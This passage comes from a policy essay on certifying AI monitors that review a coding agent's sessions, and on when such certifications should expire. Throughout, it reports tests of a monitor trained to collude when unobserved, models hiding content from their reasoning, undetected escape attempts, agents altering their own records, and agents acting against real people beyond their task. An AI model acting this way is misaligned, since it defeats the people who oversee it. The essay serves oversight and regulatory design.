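> 2. Use. The Company may rely on the monitor to read full records of coding sessions on its customer login software, including the agent's written reasoning, and to send suspicious sessions to human reviewers.
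> 3. Monitored model. This designation covers only Agent A, version 7.2.
> 4. Honesty. Testers trained a copy of the monitor to pass harmful sessions only when nobody was checking. The copy then passed 31% of 2,000 harmful sessions that looked like tests and 32% of 2,000 that closely resembled real use.
> 5. Competence. At the filed threshold, the monitor missed 1 of 300 independent planted cases and wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless sessions.
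> 6. Independence. The monitor and the agent have different developers and base models. Training records show no use of the agent's outputs. On 400 harder cases, their errors had a correlation of 0.1.
> 7. Limits. The Authority makes no finding about other uses of the monitor or about kinds of harm absent from the planted cases.
> 8. Conditions. The monitor must read every session before the resulting change goes live. A person must review every flag before releasing the change. The Company must keep running hidden planted cases and report every harmful session it learns the monitor missed. The Company's head of security is responsible for meeting these conditions.
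> 9. Effect. While the Company meets the conditions, the Authority will presume that its monitoring is adequate, unless evidence shows otherwise. This designation is not a defence to liability.
> 10. End. This designation ends when the monitor or the agent changes, or on the date in the schedule, whichever comes first.

One miss in 300 puts the upper bound on the miss rate at about 1.6%. The one-point difference in the honesty test could be due to chance, but with samples of this size the true difference could be as large as about four points. So the test shows that the copy was bad at choosing when to stay silent, but doesn't rule out some ability to do so. If the Company runs 5,000 sessions, the monitor will raise about ten false alarms a week, few enough for a person to review them all.

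A frontier model might do better on the competence test but fail the honesty test, because it could learn to recognise which sessions were tests. The Authority could still certify its tested performance, but would have to replace the fourth clause with a statement that the Authority makes no finding about honesty. The Company would then know that it needed another safeguard, such as a second monitor or people reading a sample of the sessions the first monitor passed.

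## When the designation should expire

The specimen designation for the login monitor ends when the monitor or the agent changes, or on a date in its schedule. It needs an end date because most of what it depends on lies outside the monitor's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Some of it changes within months, even though the weights can stay the same for years.

### How an unchanged monitor can lose its claim to trust

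The most obvious reason for the designation to expire is that the company starts using a better agent. The specimen monitor missed 1 of 300 planted cases, but those cases were suited to the agent the company was using at the time. If the next agent writes subtler code, or explains its changes more persuasively, the same monitor might miss 1 in 20. It would still score just as well on the old cases, so retesting it on them wouldn't reveal the problem.

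People may also discover that the monitor can do more than the certifier thought. Suppose researchers publish a better way to bring out a model's abilities, and testers try it on a copy of the monitor. The copy lets through 5% of harmful sessions that look like tests and 40% of those that look real, whereas the original honesty test found almost no difference between the two rates. New tools can also add to what the monitor can do. If the company gives it a memory, for example, it can compare sessions and may learn to recognize planted cases.

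The company can change the deployment without changing either model. It might let the agent work on the payment system, or send the monitor session records three times as long as those in the test.

Finally, researchers may revise the science behind a pass mark. AISI found that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how testers made the cases. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 and was already out of service (Faisal, 2026, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*). If a regulator had designated it based on the lower figure, AISI's findings would have removed the basis for the designation, even though the monitor had not changed.

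These causes call for different responses. A new agent or a new deployment makes a true finding false from that day on. Better elicitation or better science usually shows that the finding was wrong from the start, so the monitor may also have misjudged sessions that the company thought were safe. In that case the company has to recheck old sessions as well as find a new monitor.

### Safety arguments that "silently expire"

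In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined how oversight of AI models might get worse. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, and reviewed the research literature. They identified more than twenty ways current methods could degrade, and concluded that the foundations of oversight are likely to erode unless developers act.

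They reason that oversight works today partly because of properties that nobody guaranteed. For example, models usually reason in text that people can read, and have only a limited ability to game tests. In a summary of the work, Taylor advises developers to state which of these properties their safety claims rely on and to forecast whether they will last, so that safety arguments do not "silently expire". AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that developers don't routinely track many of these properties, so they could miss some of the loss.

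The experts disagreed about how bad this will be, including whether models that reason without text will replace today's. Taylor thought oversight in May was "not great, not terrible", and that people could usually catch models that deliberately misbehaved. One possible change, models that keep updating their weights between sessions, would undermine the specimen designation in particular, because a designation for "version 4.1" would mean little if the monitor kept changing slightly.

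AISI then tracked some of these properties while testing new models before release. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties were weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the figures.

The login monitor reads the agent's reasoning as well as its code, so two changes in recent models matter for it. First, models have less need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the tests managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Second, recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on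 how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

Monitors that see only actions also did worse. In the least protected of AISI's simulated environments, 45% of escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. A newer model that AISI did not identify escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts, which suggests that the rate is not rising steadily. Monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

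Developers have noticed similar changes. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than its predecessors, and that OpenAI found monitors markedly less able to use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching, so a company could weaken its monitor just by mentioning it in the agent's instructions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own.

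This work gives a regulator a reason to write into the designation the properties that the monitor's test result depended on. If the monitor passed by reading the agent's reasoning, the company should have to show, for each new agent, that its reasoning is as informative as the tested agent's was. Nobody in this work tested how long a certificate should last.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers state how long a safety case is valid and justify that period. Google's documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro contained only a rough equivalent. If a model stayed below an alert threshold, Google assumed that any model it built before the next regular test would stay below the danger level. The external reviewers objected that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth also make a product more useful, so the developer is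 working to increase abilities that would invalidate its case. They wanted the case to specify what behaviour would show that it no longer held.

That objection is weaker for a monitor with frozen weights, since nobody is making it more capable. It still applies fully to the agent and to any replacement monitor.

### Five kinds of trigger

A regulator could end a designation on a fixed date, when the capability gap gets too wide, when anyone modifies the system, when an incident or new finding casts doubt on it, or when the monitor starts failing its ongoing tests.

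| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Slow changes that nobody reported | Anything that happens before the date | Renew just before adopting a much stronger agent |
| Capability gap | An agent that has outgrown its monitor | New uses, and hidden abilities in the monitor | Understate the agent's score or inflate the monitor's |
| Any modification | New versions, tools, instructions and uses | Discoveries about an unchanged system | Call a change minor, or split it into small steps |
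| Incident or new finding | Failures that nobody predicted | Harm that nobody discovers | Avoid looking, or report late |
| Continuous retesting | A rising miss rate on planted cases | Harm unlike the planted cases | Tune the monitor to the test, or recognise the test |

With a fixed term, the developer must produce fresh evidence by a set date or lose the designation, even if nobody has noticed a problem. The right length depends on how fast the field moves and how well people understand the tests. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, which favors a term of months rather than years. But a very short term would be impractical, because an auditor who needs three months to examine a monitor can't usefully renew its designation every four months.

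Ending the designation after any modification is the strictest rule, but a company that finds a fault in the monitor's instructions might leave it unfixed to avoid a new audit. If the regulator exempts minor changes, the company can make a large change in small steps. For example, ten updates to the agent could each raise the monitor's miss rate by half a percentage point, taking it from 1% to 6%. The regulator should therefore compare every update with the version the auditor tested rather than the previous one.

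An incident trigger works only if someone finds out about the incident. This has been fairly easy so far because, as Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, current models are still relatively bad at concealment, and agents in recent incidents left a lot of evidence in their reasoning and in system logs. Rein recommends treating the systems that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. The precaution is reasonable. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own records, although their reasoning made the attempts plain. If agents get better at concealment, a year without known incidents will become weaker evidence that the monitor works.

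Continuous retesting gives the earliest warning of an ordinary decline. Suppose the company plants 20 independent harmful cases a week and suspends the designation if the monitor misses at least two of the 80 cases in any four-week period. If the monitor's true miss rate rises to 5%, the rule has about a 91% chance of catching the change within one period. If the rate stays at 1 in 300, the monitor will still fail by chance in about 3% of periods, which means at least one false alarm in roughly one year out of three. A failed retest should therefore lead to a suspension and a larger test before anyone revokes the designation.

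Retesting also requires the company to keep replacing the cases. If it planted the same 80 every month, its staff could adjust the monitor's instructions until the monitor caught all of them, and the score would no longer show how well it catches other cases. New cases can also be unrealistic in ways the earlier ones were not.

No single trigger covers all four causes of expiry. Retesting and checking each new agent deal with a worsening miss rate, while a duty to report incidents and new research deals with mistakes in the original finding. The expiry date covers whatever the other triggers miss.

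### A gap trigger on the Epoch Capabilities Index

A capability-gap trigger appeals to regulators because they can calculate it from published figures. One candidate measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score. The highest score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. In November 2026 the highest was 174, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

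Suppose a monitor scores 160 and the regulator permits a gap of 21 points. The gap is now 14, so 7 points remain:

time left = (permitted gap − present gap) / growth of the frontier = (21 − 14) / 14 = 0.5 years

The monitor would lose its designation in six months. But the frontier rose from 169 to 174 between September and November 2026. At that pace, 2.5 points a month, the 7 points would last only 2.8 months. Two months is too short to establish a new trend, and one strong release could account for the whole rise. Still, a company that planned for six months might have to replace its monitor in less than half that time.

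The scores are also imprecise. Epoch gives GPT-5.6 Sol, which is close in ability to the hypothetical monitor, a score of 161.1, with a 90% interval from 158.7 to 164.4. That interval spans almost 6 points, about five months of progress at the usual rate. On the long-run trend, the monitor's designation would last a little over four months if its true score were 158, but it would last more than eight months if the score were 163. Scores can also change after publication. ProPakistani reported a score of 161 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Epoch's later table lists 162.5.

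The permitted gap of 21 points is also invented. It corresponds to 18 months of progress on the long-run trend, but no experiment shows that monitors begin to fail at that gap. The regulator would have to measure miss rates at several gaps before choosing a figure, and might find a different one for each kind of harm.

A general index may also be a poor guide to the skills that matter. Gemini 3 Pro scores at least 7 points above every version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in Epoch's table, yet Google found no consistent improvement in stealth or situational awareness between the two. Conversely, GPT-6 Astra scored 169, less than 7 points above Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June, but in AISI's tests it could solve problems without written working that were nearly seven times as long as any earlier model had managed. Under an index trigger, the two advances would have counted as about the same size.

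A regulator could instead measure the gap between open and closed models on one skill, rather than on a general index. AISI does this for cybersecurity and found that the openly available models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. On Epoch's general index, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored slightly below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than eight months earlier. Both estimates are rough, and an error of a month or two matters when the designation may last less than three months.

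The trigger should use the score of the agent that the monitor watches, which isn't necessarily the most capable model in the world. If the login company's agent scores 165, the gap to the monitor is 5 points, and it will stay at 5 until the company replaces the agent. The gap may then jump past the limit in a day. AI developers often use models internally before release, so their agents may have no public score. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* notes that outsiders could not independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. It also describes how evaluators could either count a failure when Claude Fable 5 refused a task or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer, so the same model could get different scores. A developer that wanted its agent to look closer to the monitor would prefer the method that gave the agent a lower score.

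The most serious flaw in a gap trigger is that it tests only competence. If better elicitation showed that the monitor's score was really 168, the gap would shrink from 14 to 6 and the designation would last longer. Yet a certifier who had trusted the monitor because it was weak would now have less reason to trust it. A designation that relies on the monitor being weak needs upper limits on both its relevant abilities and the gap.

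For these reasons, the index is better used to trigger a retest than to end the designation automatically. When the gap reaches, say, 18 points, the company could be required to repeat the planted cases with its current agent. Whether the designation continued would depend on the results.

### Precedents in law and cryptography

Article 52(5) of the EU's AI Act already lets a developer ask the European Commission to reconsider a decision to label its model a systemic risk. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The developer must wait at least six months after the decision before asking, and at least another six months after a refusal before asking again.

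A regulator could require a developer that had lost a designation to wait six months and give new reasons before reapplying. Without the waiting period, the developer could keep resubmitting the same monitor until it passed by luck. Requiring new reasons would also stop it from resubmitting the old evidence. But the delay should bind only the developer, because a regulator that learned in week two that a monitor ignored real harm could not reasonably wait until month six to withdraw its approval.

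Article 44 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, limits how long certificates last for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in medical devices or border control. The limit is five years for products already covered by EU safety law and four years for other high-risk uses. The assessor can extend a certificate after reassessing the system. The assessor must suspend, withdraw or restrict it if the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline.

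A maximum term with early withdrawal suits monitors well, but four years is far too long. GPT-4 scored 126 on Epoch's index when OpenAI released it in March 2023. If an assessor had certified a monitor for GPT-4 that month for four years, the certificate would still have been valid in November 2026, by which time the frontier had risen by 48 points.

Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is roughly an unplanned change that affects whether the system complies with the law, or any change to its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes do not count if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. A designation could likewise list permitted changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake in the monitor's instructions or moving it to faster hardware. The list would remove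 much of the incentive to leave faults unfixed. It could not include replacing the agent, because nobody can assess an agent that doesn't exist yet.

The closest parallel to a fixed monitor facing an improving opponent is in cryptography, where an encryption key stays the same while attackers get faster computers and better methods. In 2011 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) told federal agencies to stop creating digital signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys after 2013. It did so before anyone had publicly broken a key of that size. An attacker would break an RSA key by factoring a large number, and the largest RSA number that researchers had publicly factored at the time had 768 bits. NIST also let agencies keep checking old signatures made with the shorter keys if they accepted the risk. A regulator could similarly let a company keep using an old monitor with the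 old agent while barring it from watching a new one.

Cryptographers can estimate how much computation the best known attack needs and how quickly that amount is becoming affordable, but nobody can yet calculate how much more capable an agent must become before a particular monitor can no longer interpret its actions. NIST's earlier guidance had allowed this level of security only through 2010, but NIST extended the deadline because agencies needed more time to replace their systems. Companies with expiring monitors will probably ask for extensions too.

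### When no replacement qualifies

A designation may expire when the company has no better monitor to use. The obvious replacement is a stronger model, but it may be too capable for anyone to show that it is honest. The regulator that granted the designation then has to decide whether the agent can keep working.

The best argument for a grace period is that an expired monitor usually still works to some extent. Suppose a company runs 5,000 sessions a week and one in 1,000 contains a harmful change, which makes 20 harmful changes in four weeks. The monitor missed 1% of such changes when the auditor tested it, but it now misses 10% because the agent has improved. Over a four-week grace period, it would miss about 2 harmful changes, compared with 0.2 at the earlier rate. If the company switched the monitor off and kept the agent running, all 20 would get past this safeguard. An expired designation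 should therefore never require a company to remove the monitor while the agent is still running.

Stopping the agent also has drawbacks. The agent may be the company's main way of fixing security faults, and the company's human programmers may no longer know the code well enough to take over at once. A company that expects an immediate halt also has a strong incentive to hide the evidence that would cause one.

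The case for halting the agent is that even 2 harmful changes may be too many if each could expose every customer's account. Temporary permission also tends to become permanent, because once the regulator has granted one extension, refusing the next means stopping a service that customers use every day, and the developer has had little reason to hurry. Meanwhile, another upgrade to the agent may raise the monitor's miss rate from 10% to 20%.

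The response to an expired designation should depend more on why it expired than on how inconvenient a halt would be. If a date has passed or the capability gap has reached its limit, and recent planted cases show only a small decline in the monitor's detection rate, a short grace period is reasonable. If the regulator has found evidence that the monitor chooses when to stay silent, the calculation above no longer applies. The 10% it misses might include the most damaging changes, and planted cases would not reveal how many. The agent should then stop until the company has another way to check its work.

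AISI faced a comparable choice about its own work. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designed the tests. By 1 October it had made the changes and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A research institute can postpone tests more easily than a company can stop maintaining its login software. But because AISI had set the conditions for resuming in advance, the end of the pause depended on meeting them, not on how impatient people became.

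The company may also be able to go back to the previous agent. If the designation lapsed because Agent A, version 8, was too capable for the monitor, the evidence for version 7.2 may still be valid. The company would lose some speed and quality but keep a working service. It would need to keep the old agent available, which its supplier might not allow, so a regulator could make continued availability a condition of the designation from the start.

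If no earlier agent is available, the regulator could allow a single grace period of perhaps 30 days, and the original designation would set its length. During that time the company could not upgrade the agent or give it access to new systems, and a person would have to read every change to code that controls access to accounts. If no monitor had qualified by the end of the period, the agent could still propose changes, but only people could release them.
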